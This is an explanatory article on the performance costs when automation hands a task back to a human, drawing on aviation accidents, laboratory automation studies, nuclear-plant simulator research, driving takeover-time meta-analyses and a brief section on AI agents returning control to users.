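# Transition costs when automation hands control back to a human operator

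## What a handback is and which costs it has

A handback is the moment when automation returns control of an unfinished task to a person. Some handbacks are planned, as when a pilot switches off the autopilot before landing. Others happen because the person or the machine requests them, or because something has failed. The transition cost is how much slower and more error-prone people tend to be for a while after a handback than if they had been doing the task by hand all along. Most of what researchers know about it comes from cockpits, control rooms and partly self-driving cars. Transition costs are now also a question for AI agents, programs that work through a task on a computer and sometimes leave the rest to their user.

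### One handback, minute by minute

On February 19, 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder and the crew's statements.

Until 10:11 the automation held altitude and heading through light turbulence, and moved the throttles back and forth to keep the speed steady. At 10:11:10 it moved the throttles forward again, and three of the four engines sped up. The outer engine on the right wing did not, and it went out a minute and a half later.

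The uneven thrust pushed the plane to the right. A pilot would have countered with the rudder, which this autopilot did not control. The autopilot instead turned the control wheel to the left, reaching 7 degrees at 10:12:30, about 20 degrees half a minute later, and its limit of 22.9 degrees at 10:13:43. From then on the plane rolled slowly to the right. Apart from the falling airspeed, the only early sign of trouble was the angle of the wheel, and the captain did not have his hands on it. When the roll began to show on the attitude indicator, which displays the plane's tilt relative to the horizon, he was watching the airspeed indicator next to it.

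At 10:14:50 he switched off the autopilot to get the nose down faster and regain speed. By then the plane had banked 64 degrees. Ten seconds later the control wheel was turned 59 degrees to the right, in the direction of the roll, and it did not go hard left until 10:15:07. The plane rolled all the way around and lost 10,000 feet in about half a minute. Inside the cloud, the pilots saw that the horizon line on their attitude indicators was vertical and decided that the instruments had failed. The flight engineer decided that the other three engines had failed too. The investigators found no evidence that the instruments had failed, and they rejected the flight engineer's belief because the engines were running at or near idle.

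The captain regained control only when the plane came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the real horizon. By 10:17:13, two minutes and 23 seconds after the handback, the plane was in fairly stable flight near 9,500 feet. At 10:19:49 the crew radioed "Condition normal now" and said they would carry on to Los Angeles. During the climb, the flight engineer noticed that some of the landing gear was down and that one hydraulic system was empty. Large pieces of the tail had also broken off. The crew diverted to San Francisco. Two of the 274 people aboard were seriously hurt.

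Most handbacks are much less dramatic, but they have the same parts. The automation runs for a time, then hands over control with or without a signal. The person works out what is going on, takes a first action, and gradually returns to normal performance. On this flight there was no signal, and much of the working out happened after the first action.

One accident cannot show how much the autopilot contributed. It was past two in the morning Taiwan time, and cloud hid the horizon. The NTSB considered fatigue and boredom and concluded that the captain's performance did not point to them. It blamed his preoccupation with the engine and the airspeed, and his reliance on an autopilot that had masked the approaching loss of control. According to his training manual, he should have disengaged the autopilot when the engine failed, which would have left him correcting the growing imbalance by hand.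 The engine failure itself was survivable. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both times the crew restarted it at a lower altitude and continued the flight.

### Bainbridge's argument

Two years before that flight, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described how an operator could end up in such a position. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist in London who mainly studied industrial process plants, argued that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over is the hardest part of the work, and the automation has removed the practice that would keep the operator good at it.

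She described how several kinds of skill decline. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects, and the process swings around its target. Someone who has only been watching gradually goes back to controlling the process like a novice. This person also cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment ago. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often.

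The operator also needs what Bainbridge called working storage, a running picture of what the process is doing, what it will do next, and what he or she has already decided to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so a person who has to take over within seconds has to act without it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

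A handback often comes because something has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but has less skill and a heavier workload. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the trend is beyond control, which fits the case of the 747's control wheel.

These losses call for different remedies. The captain of the 747 was not obviously out of practice. He had almost 3,750 hours on the type and had handled engine failures on eleven simulator training flights, although he had never handled one in the air and his airline did not train recovery from extreme attitudes. At 10:14:50 he plainly lacked the running picture, and more practice at flying by hand would not by itself have supplied it.

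Bainbridge's paper is a few pages of argument that relies on other people's studies, and the argument depends on how often operators have to step in. She wrote that operators get plenty of experience as part of their normal work where alarms go off all day, and that the most reliable systems, which rarely need anybody, may need the greatest investment in training.

### Situation awareness

Later researchers mostly call the running picture situation awareness. The standard definition, given by Endsley in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, level 2 is understanding what they mean, and level 3 is projecting what they will do in the near future.

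The levels can fail separately. The captain did not perceive the angle of the wheel (level 1). The crew then saw their attitude indicators but mistook a correct reading for an instrument fault (level 2). Earlier, nobody had anticipated that the autopilot, which did not control the rudder, would reach the limit of its ability to correct (level 3). A display that makes the wheel angle more visible helps with the first failure but may do little for the other two.

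People who have lost this awareness, or the skill to act on it, are worse at noticing trouble and at resuming the task. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, which Endsley divides into loss of skill and loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness fades quickly. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) calls it "perishable" and notes that whoever takes over a task must either get it from the previous worker's report or spend time rebuilding it.

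### How much the machine was doing, and who ended it

A person loses track of different things depending on which parts of a task the machine has taken over. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In a hospital, a monitor can flag abnormal symptoms, a program can combine them into a diagnosis and recommend a treatment, and an infusion pump can deliver it. The stages are fairly independent, so a doctor can still choose the treatment freely after a fully automatic diagnosis.

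Each stage can also be automated to different levels. When choosing an action, for instance, software might offer a list of options, pick one and go ahead unless the person objects, or decide without asking anyone. The degree of automation depends on how many stages the machine covers and how fully it covers each. It is a ranking rather than a quantity, and the definition doesn't determine whether a system that covers an early stage completely is more automated than one that covers a later stage slightly.

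Tasks in the same cockpit can be automated to different degrees. On the 747, automation handled all four stages of keeping speed and heading, but almost none of dealing with the dead engine. The flight engineer had to read the gauges, diagnose the fault, choose a procedure and move the throttle himself, so the crew's attention went to the engine.

Changes of control also differ in who starts them. In an operator-initiated change, the person decides to take the task back, while in a system-initiated change, the machine gives it up, with or without warning. Operator-initiated changes are probably easier, because people can choose their moment and look around beforehand, but who started the change is a poor guide to whether the operator was ready. The captain switched off the autopilot himself, which formally made the change operator-initiated, but the autopilot had already been at its limit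 for 67 seconds.

Handbacks are routine in adaptive automation, where either the system or the operator can raise or lower the machine's share of the task during the work. *Evaluating Two Aspects of Direct Manipulation in Advanced Cockpits* (Ballas, Heitmeyer and Pérez, 1992) describes a typical arrangement in which a pilot has two tasks. The computer takes over one task whenever the other becomes difficult and gives it back once the difficulty has passed. This reduces the pilot's workload at the busiest moments but adds a handback each time.

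### Three costs, measured separately

"Handbacks are costly" can mean at least three things, and studies often mix them.

- **Takeover time** is the time from the request, or from the event that makes a takeover necessary, until the person first acts on the controls.
- **Quality of control** is how well the person then performs: how smoothly a driver steers, or how close a pilot stays to the intended altitude.
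- **Errors of judgement** are wrong beliefs about what is happening, and the wrong decisions that follow from them.

Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, shows that a pilot can take over quickly and still fly the plane badly. *Accident to the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447 on 1st June 2009* (2011), a note from the French accident investigation agency (BEA), sets out the sequence of events but does not explain why the pilots acted as they did. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disengaged, followed by the automatic thrust control. Within about ten seconds, the pilot flying had said "I have the controls" and made an input, so a study that recorded only takeover time would have scored this handback as a success. The plane then climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute while rolling from side to side. It stalled, meaning that the wings no longer produced enough lift, and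 the pilot's inputs remained mainly nose-up, the wrong response to a stall. The plane fell for three and a half minutes with its engines working.

Takeover time also depends on when the clock starts. For the 747, it is three minutes and 40 seconds from when the engine failed to respond, 67 seconds from when the autopilot reached its limit, and almost zero from the press of the disconnect button. People can also trade one cost for another. A driver who grabs the wheel without looking takes over sooner but may steer badly and have a worse outcome than one who looks first.

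For tasks made up of many similar responses there is a neater measure. Ballas and colleagues define the automation deficit as the initial drop in performance when someone resumes a task that a machine has been doing. The drop can show as slower or less accurate responses, or as a feeling of stress or of not being in control. For response times it is a simple difference:

automation deficit = first response time after the handback − a later response time

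In their own experiment on cockpit displays, the later response was the seventh decision.

Suppose an air traffic controller gets a task back from automation and needs 4.2 seconds for the first decision and 2.9 seconds for the seventh (the numbers are invented). The automation deficit is the difference, 4.2 − 2.9 = 1.3 seconds. If the same controller would need 2.7 seconds when working by hand throughout, the transition cost in time for the first decision is 4.2 − 2.7 = 1.5 seconds. The transition cost is 0.2 seconds larger than the deficit because, at the seventh decision, the controller was still 0.2 seconds slower than when working by hand throughout.

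If the seventh decision instead takes 4.1 seconds, the deficit shrinks to 0.1 seconds, even though the first decision is still 1.5 seconds late and the controller has barely recovered. A small deficit can therefore mean that the controller performed well from the start or that they kept performing poorly, and only a comparison with uninterrupted manual work can distinguish the two.

### AI agents

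An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a file system or a terminal. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts until it has finished or needs something from a person. In its example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when the expense system flags a hotel bill as too high. The agent does not know the limit, so it stops and asks whether to look up the company's policy.

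That is more a question than a handback, since the agent continues once it has an answer. Other stops return work to the user. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent pauses when a task requires a login and prompts the user to take over its browser. A reviewer for Android Authority watched it fill an online shopping cart with pizza ingredients in four minutes and then return control at the checkout, where the reviewer had to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out), log in and pay. Runs can also end because the agent has reached its turn limit or hit an error, according to Anthropic's developer documentation. The user is then left with the rest of the task.

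Here too, either side can initiate a transfer of control. The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the user can take over and later return control, and that the agent can assign control to the user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of why these transfers happen in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, using reasons classified by Claude. When the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Of the four stages, this returns the choice to the user and leaves execution with the machine. Another 12% of stops were requests for missing credentials or access. When users interrupted, 7% did so because they had enough help to proceed alone and another 7% because they wanted to take the next step themselves, so roughly one interruption in seven looks like an operator-initiated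 handback.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that Bainbridge's irony applies to AI agents, because the more people use them, the more they lose the skill and awareness needed to supervise them. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns overreliance and fading skills among people who use AI, rather than how long someone takes to pick up a half-finished task. The reviewer probably needed very little effort to take over at the pizza checkout login, because the cart was visible and the next step was obvious. A programmer whose agent stops on an error after changing thirty files is closer to Bainbridge's operator. One large difference is that the files will stay as they are while the programmer reads them, whereas the 747 lost altitude from 41,000 feet during the handback.

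## Why operators lose track while automation works

The captain of the 747 was awake and reading his instruments while the autopilot reached the limit of what it could correct, so inattention alone does not explain why he lost track of the plane. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris listed three ways automation might cause people to lose track. People may monitor a machine less carefully than their own work, because watching is tiring or because they trust the machine. They may process information passively and understand less of what they see. Or the automation may remove feedback, such as the feel of a control wheel turning.

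All three causes can be present in the same cockpit, but they have different implications. If operators lose track only because they look too little, those who do look should keep track. If passive processing is the cause, an operator can look at the right gauge and still miss what it means. If the feedback is poor, even an attentive operator who thinks hard may lack the information to keep track.

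### Monitoring

The best evidence on monitoring comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), a Berlin laboratory study in which 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system ran by itself until a valve, sensor or mixer failed. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair, and keep the affected part of the system stable by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took.

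One group of 14 worked by hand throughout. The other three groups of 14 each had a different aid:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault and left the rest to the student.
- The recommendation aid also listed the actions to take.
- The action aid also carried them out, once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks. Everyone worked by hand in the first and fifth blocks, and the aids were available in the three between. The researchers had warned the students that the aids were not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

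Late in the fourth block, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, and the type of aid made no significant difference. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Each reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which ones each student had opened. Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the readings they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and the other eleven had opened them all. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who missed it carried on at their usual pace.

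That difference in pace suggests, but does not prove, that the eleven were looking without taking anything in. In a second experiment, with 88 students and only the action aid, the researchers therefore stopped the simulation right after each student decided whether to accept a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had seen. Eleven of these students had accepted it, six of them without checking everything. Of the five who had checked everything, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the diagnosis, when it was much too low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway.

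Skipped checks explain 13 of the 29 errors in the two experiments. Most of the others look like what Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing", although the direct evidence for this is what four students remembered.

Seeing the aid fail helped students a great deal. Half of the students in the second experiment had already seen it fail once, at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen a failure. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen the early failure kept checking about 97% of the necessary readings, even as their trust in the aid slowly recovered. Those who had not seen it checked 92%.

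### Passive processing

Endsley and Kiris tested the second explanation with a navigation task in which an expert system (a program that applies specialist rules) helped people choose a route. Participants worked at one of five levels of automation, from lowest to highest: they decided alone, the system advised them, it acted with their consent, it acted unless they objected, or it decided everything. The researchers measured situation awareness with questions about the task and timed people's decisions after the expert system failed.

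After the automation failed, people who had been working with it took longer to decide, and slower decisions were associated with lower situation awareness. Under full automation, people could still report the basic facts of the situation (level 1 of situation awareness) but understood less of what those facts meant (level 2). They had evidently been looking at the information, so Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness.

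Sources disagree somewhat about which group suffered most. Manzey and colleagues report that it was the group whose system acted with the person's consent, but a later meta-analysis ranks recovery in this experiment as generally worse the more the system did.

Deciding for oneself might matter because people remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. In a combat flying task described in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster to what they were monitoring when the computer found and identified the target but left the weapon release to them than when it did everything. This result fits the memory explanation but does not separate the first two explanations, since a pilot who has to make the final decision also has a reason to keep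 watching.

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) got a contrary result with an earlier version of the life-support simulation. They compared two aids. One diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, and the other also carried out the actions unless the operator vetoed them. According to Manzey and colleagues, people with the more automated aid controlled the system better manually after the automation failed completely, and they had also spent more time cross-checking the aid's diagnoses.

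If that is right, operators can keep track of a system without carrying out the actions themselves, because they can use the time the machine saves them to watch it. The veto may have mattered here, because it came with a fixed waiting period in which there was little to do but check, whereas the people who had to act by hand were under more time pressure. The action aid in the later Berlin experiment had no such waiting period, and students could confirm its diagnosis as fast as they liked. With it, they took 20.9 seconds on average to order the correct repair, against about 28 seconds with the other two aids, and they skipped more of the checks on the most complicated faults. Practice also makes Lorenz and colleagues' result hard to interpret, since their participants improved a lot with it during the experiment.

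### Feedback

The evidence that poor feedback makes operators lose track comes mostly from accidents. Automation has camouflaged trouble, in Bainbridge's sense, on other planes besides the 747. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study automation in nuclear plants, cite Air Transat Flight 236, where active automation hid the failure of a component, and Aeroflot-Nord Flight 821, where it compensated for unusual control conditions until it disengaged.

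Automation can also give feedback that is easy to misread. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. One possible cause, according to Endsley, is that the crew entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A crew that made this mistake would have misunderstood what the autopilot was going to do even while actively flying the approach.

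Experiments provide less evidence about feedback because they seldom vary it separately. In the Berlin study, all students had access to the same readings, so the display cannot explain why the aids led to different results. However, for two hours the students with the action aid made no adjustments of their own during a repair, so they got no feedback on how the oxygen level would respond.

### Back to manual work

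This may be why the action aid was the only one that caused trouble in the fifth block, when all the students worked by hand again. Manzey and colleagues compared this return-to-manual performance (how well people do a task by hand after automation stops doing it) with the same students' work in the first block.

The share of correct diagnoses did not change significantly in any group, and the students found faults faster than at the start, probably because of practice. The groups differed in how long the oxygen level stayed outside its target range during a fault. Students who had used the diagnosis aid or the recommendation aid had improved considerably since the first block, while those who had used the action aid had become slightly worse. The effect was weak. It reached statistical significance when the researchers pooled the first two groups and compared them with the third, and they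 had lost four students' data to technical problems.

The students did worse only at the part of the work they had stopped doing. All three aids had taken over diagnosis, but the students had kept checking the diagnoses, which seems to have been enough to maintain the skill. Only the action aid had taken over stabilising the system, and its users had nothing comparable to check.

This result is more about practice than awareness. The fifth block began after a short break, and nobody had to take over a half-finished repair. It also followed only two hours of automation, and the researchers warn that performance may suffer more in real jobs, where skills can decline over months and years.

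*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared many ways of dividing a control task between person and computer. According to a summary by Manzey and colleagues, people had trouble returning to manual work, particularly after the computer had been carrying out the actions.

### Does more automation cost more?

If each of these causes gets stronger as the machine does more, a higher degree of automation should make the handback worse. Christopher Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. More automation improves performance while it works but makes performance worse when it fails.

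In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the idea with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments that had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment, first by degree of automation and then by how well people did. They recorded a tie in performance when the difference was not statistically significant.

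For each experiment, they then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of conditions. Tau is +1 if the more automated condition has the higher score in every pair, −1 if it has the lower score in every pair, and 0 if it scores higher as often as lower. They averaged the taus across experiments.

| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average tau |
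|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.24 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, and the evidence is strongest for routine performance. For return to manual, five of the nine experiments had a negative tau, three were at or very near zero, and one was positive. For awareness, five were negative, four were zero and two were positive. One of the two positive results came from Endsley and Kaber's experiment, where awareness rose with automation (+.60) and return-to-manual performance hardly varied with it (+.03). The trouble they found with automated actions does not show up in the +.03, probably because tau measures a steady trend across all the levels of automation, not a problem at some of them.

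Unlike the recovery times from driving experiments, a tau does not tell anyone how large a cost is. The Berlin experiment is a good example. It has a return-to-manual tau of −.82, which looks like a strong effect. Three aids make three pairs. If the first two aids tie and the third is worse than both, no pair agrees, two pairs disagree and one is tied, and the version of the formula that corrects for ties gives

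tau = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −.82

The result would be the same whether the third group had let the oxygen level drift for ten seconds longer or ten minutes longer. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged that their coding was coarse, but they worried more that it might hide real trends.

The experiment by Lorenz and colleagues has a tau of −.33, although the more automated aid was supposed to be better for recovery. The two can be consistent. With three conditions, a tau of −.33 would result if people recovered best after working by hand throughout, worst after using the aid that only recommends, and somewhere in between after using the aid that acts. Both aids would then have impaired recovery compared with working by hand, but the more automated aid would have impaired it less.

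### A jump when automation chooses the action?

The meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues is best known for its claim that return-to-manual performance drops sharply once automation moves from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared conditions on both sides of this line, the average tau for return-to-manual performance was −.90, compared with −.34 across all experiments. Onnasch and colleagues recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual work is a serious concern.

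The −.90 appears to rest on two experiments, because only two of the six have an entry for return-to-manual performance in the table of results. One is the Berlin experiment with the three aids (−.82), and the other is a 2011 study of decision aids and sleep loss by the same three researchers, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (−1.00). They average −.91, which matches the published figure within rounding. Without these two, the remaining seven experiments average about −.17.

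The first experiment also does not support a jump in cost when automation goes from diagnosing a problem to recommending what to do. Students whose aid recommended actions improved as much by hand as those who received only a diagnosis. The cost appeared only when the aid also carried out the actions. The second experiment has the strongest return-to-manual cost in the meta-analysis, but awareness did not vary with the degree of automation, so lost awareness is not an obvious explanation for that cost.

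The claim could still be true, since it fits the generation effect and what Endsley and Kiris found. But two small experiments from one laboratory are not enough to show where between diagnosis and action the transition cost begins, or whether it rises sharply at any point.

### Nuclear plant operators

Most of this evidence comes from students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that it varied with automation. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, has a figure for return to manual control, which is zero. Onnasch and colleagues had compared students with experts and seen no difference in the pattern, but they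 had too few experts to be likely to find one.

Conversely, students may be too well trained to represent most users of generative AI. The students had hours of instruction and a single well-defined task, while most users have neither. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the lumberjack effect holds for such users.

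In a 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning reviewed four much more realistic studies, run in nuclear plant simulators. In one of these, from 2009, automation took a plant from cold start-up to half power, and experts searched the records for moments when operators had fallen out of the loop. They flagged 17 of 144 cases as probable, but after a closer look the researchers concluded that the expected drop in performance was absent. In another, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Its participants were mostly engineers who worked alone, so it was only a partial test of how real crews behave.

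*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) started the argument. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear plant, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Awareness rose with the degree of automation, the reverse of what the lumberjack model predicts. Workload did not change, and neither did the crews' performance when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the model to complex work.

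Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in the same journal. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* they made five objections:

1. The automation never failed. The failure was a valve in the plant that did not close, while the computer system that guided the crews through their procedures kept working.
2. The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, and not what the readings were at the time.
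3. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
4. With eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, the study may have been too small to detect a difference.
5. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

For handbacks, the first objection matters most. The crews never had to take over work that the computer had suddenly dropped, so the study cannot show how such a takeover affects performance. It does show that more automated procedures did not measurably hurt these crews' performance when the plant itself had a fault.

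The second objection is also a good one, because a pilot can know that airspeed is important without knowing the current airspeed. Low statistical power could explain why the study found no effect on performance, but not why measured awareness went up.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall*, answered all five objections and did not change their conclusion. They later returned to the first objection at length in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers define automation failure too narrowly. In several airline accidents, the automation worked as designed but was using faulty sensor data, and experiments in which an aid simply stops or gives a wrong answer do not capture that. In their response to the fifteen commentaries that followed, Skraaning and Jamieson noted that no one had defended the usual staged failures as realistic. They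 answered the second objection by saying that nobody has yet sufficiently validated any measure of situation awareness for process control.

That leaves the rise in awareness hard to interpret. In another set of nuclear experiments, Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based procedures. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness fell.

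## How long people take to recover control

The lumberjack meta-analysis ranked degrees of automation but could not measure the delay from a handback in seconds. In automated driving, researchers have timed thousands of people taking back the wheel. Most of these experiments simulate cars at level 2 or level 3 on the scale set by SAE, an engineering association. Cars at both levels steer and control their own speed. The driver of a level 2 car has to keep watching the road, while the driver of a level 3 car may read or play a game but must take over when the car signals.

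### From the first glance to steady driving

When a level 3 car signals a driver who is reading to take over, the driver looks up, puts both hands on the wheel, and brakes or steers. The driving then takes a while to become steady. The driver also builds up an understanding of the traffic during this process, and may complete it before first braking or steering, or only long afterwards.

Takeover time ends at the driver's first input. Cao, Zhou and colleagues, in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, reviewed 71 papers on level 3 takeovers and found only three that timed a manoeuvre to its end. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the first input. In 30 papers timing stopped when the driver switched off the automation, and in 25 at the first manoeuvre. The steering angle that counts as a manoeuvre ranges from 0.25 to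 10 degrees, so the same driver can have different takeover times in different laboratories.

Someone who is quick at one step of taking over can still be slow or clumsy at the next. Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, in *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, describe two experiments that show this. In a study by Marberger, drivers who had been playing Tetris on a mounted tablet looked at the road two seconds later, on average, than drivers who had been listening to an audiobook, but the two groups did not differ significantly in when they touched the wheel or switched off the automation. In a study by Zeeb, drivers who had been watching a video or reading news on the car's display were about as fast as drivers without a task at looking up, grasping the wheel and switching off the automation, but they steered worse afterwards.

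Understanding the situation is the hardest step to time. The closest measures that Cao and colleagues list are based on glances, such as the time until the driver first checks a side mirror, which three papers used. But a glance shows where the driver looked, not whether they understood what they saw. Some of the Berlin students had opened the right reading and still could not say what it was.

### Takeover time in 129 studies

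*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) contains the largest collection of takeover times, drawn from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The 520 mean takeover times, one for each group or condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In the slowest condition, drivers were responding to a 60-second countdown. In one of the fastest, they had to brake as soon as a red stop sign appeared, and took 0.87 seconds.

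An average over such different situations is not much use by itself, so Zhang and colleagues used three methods to look for what made the times differ. Each method has a weakness.

They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. This gives the best evidence about causes, but each comparison drew on only 4 to 17 studies. They then correlated 18 features of the experiments with all the mean times. This used much more data, but the features were also correlated with one another, so that studies with better simulators, for example, tended to have older participants. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, and that allows for some studies having slower times overall.

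The model predicts the logarithm of takeover time, which means that each feature multiplies the time instead of adding a fixed number of seconds. Its baseline is an urgent situation in a level 3 car, with an audible request, a driver who is looking at something else with free hands, and no other traffic to consider. The predicted mean is then 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26, and low urgency multiplies it by 1.59:

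urgent, with a handheld device: 2.15 × 1.26 = 2.71 seconds

not urgent, with a handheld device: 2.15 × 1.59 × 1.26 = 4.3 seconds

The device therefore adds about 0.6 seconds when the situation is urgent and 0.9 seconds when it is not. The multiplication is an assumption of the model, but Jarosch and colleagues noticed the same pattern when they compared individual experiments.

| Change in conditions | Difference within experiments | Difference in the model |
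|---|---|---|
| More time or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other road users to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Audible request | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | not included |

The figures for other road users and audible requests within experiments come from five or fewer studies each. The −1.41 seconds is also relative to visual-only requests, which a driver looking at a phone can easily miss. Vibrating requests had the same advantage.

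Drivers took longest to resume control when they had the most time to do so. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can react from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, in which case a long takeover time is a sign of care. This may also be why the meta-analysis found no consistent effect of age, even though several experiments compared people in their twenties with people of about 70. For the same reason, Zhang and colleagues do not think designers should necessarily aim for a low mean takeover time. They would prefer longer-range sensors that give drivers more time.

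### The slowest drivers

A mean also doesn't show how many people take much longer than average, and these people matter most for safety. If drivers have eight seconds before the car reaches an obstacle, the number who need more than eight matters far more than whether the typical driver needs two or three.

Zhang and colleagues found that in conditions where drivers took longer on average to retake control, their individual times also varied more. Across 397 conditions, the correlation between the mean and the standard deviation was 0.82. Something that slows the average driver therefore tends to slow the slowest drivers more.

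Suppose that drivers need 3 seconds on average to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and have to do so within 8 seconds (the numbers are invented). If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times, about 1% of drivers will be too late. Now suppose that a distraction raises the mean by half, to 4.5 seconds. If the standard deviation stays at 1.5 seconds, just under 3% will be too late. If it also rises by half, to 2.25 seconds, about 7% will be too late, seven times as many as without the distraction.

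Part of the correlation probably arises because people take their time when the situation is relaxed, and a driver who takes 15 seconds of a 60-second countdown is in no danger. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to estimate the likelihood of a crash. They also note that the published means leave out drivers who never reacted, which makes performance look better than it was in cases where the handback failed.

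The spread in takeover times is easiest to see when drivers aren't rushed. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour. A voice said "please resume control" about a dozen times per drive, and the drivers were told to comply only when they felt it was safe. On one drive they watched the road, and on another they read *National Geographic* whenever the automation was on.

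Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), reports a median takeover time of 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading a magazine. Times ranged from 2.0 to 25.8 seconds without the magazine and from 3.2 to 21.0 seconds with it, so the slowest response came from a driver who was not reading. Drivers had to press a button on a touch screen to take over, which probably added a little to every time.

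In the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argued that designers should accommodate the full range of takeover times instead of the mean or median. Eriksson added that giving drivers seven seconds to take over, as some studies of emergencies had suggested, could make them swerve or brake harshly during an ordinary handback. Such reactions might be acceptable to avoid a crash, but they make little sense at a planned motorway exit.

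### After the first input

Far fewer experiments have followed drivers beyond the first input. Alford, Williams and colleagues call the return to the controls "takeover" and the return to a baseline level of driving "handover".

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known study of the second period. Drivers in a moving-base simulator in Leeds travelled along a motorway while the automation steered and maintained speed. The automation switched itself off every six minutes on one drive, and on another whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. Each time, the driver had to steer by hand for at least a minute. The researchers divided that minute into five-second slices and measured where drivers looked, how often they corrected the steering, and how much the car wandered in its lane.

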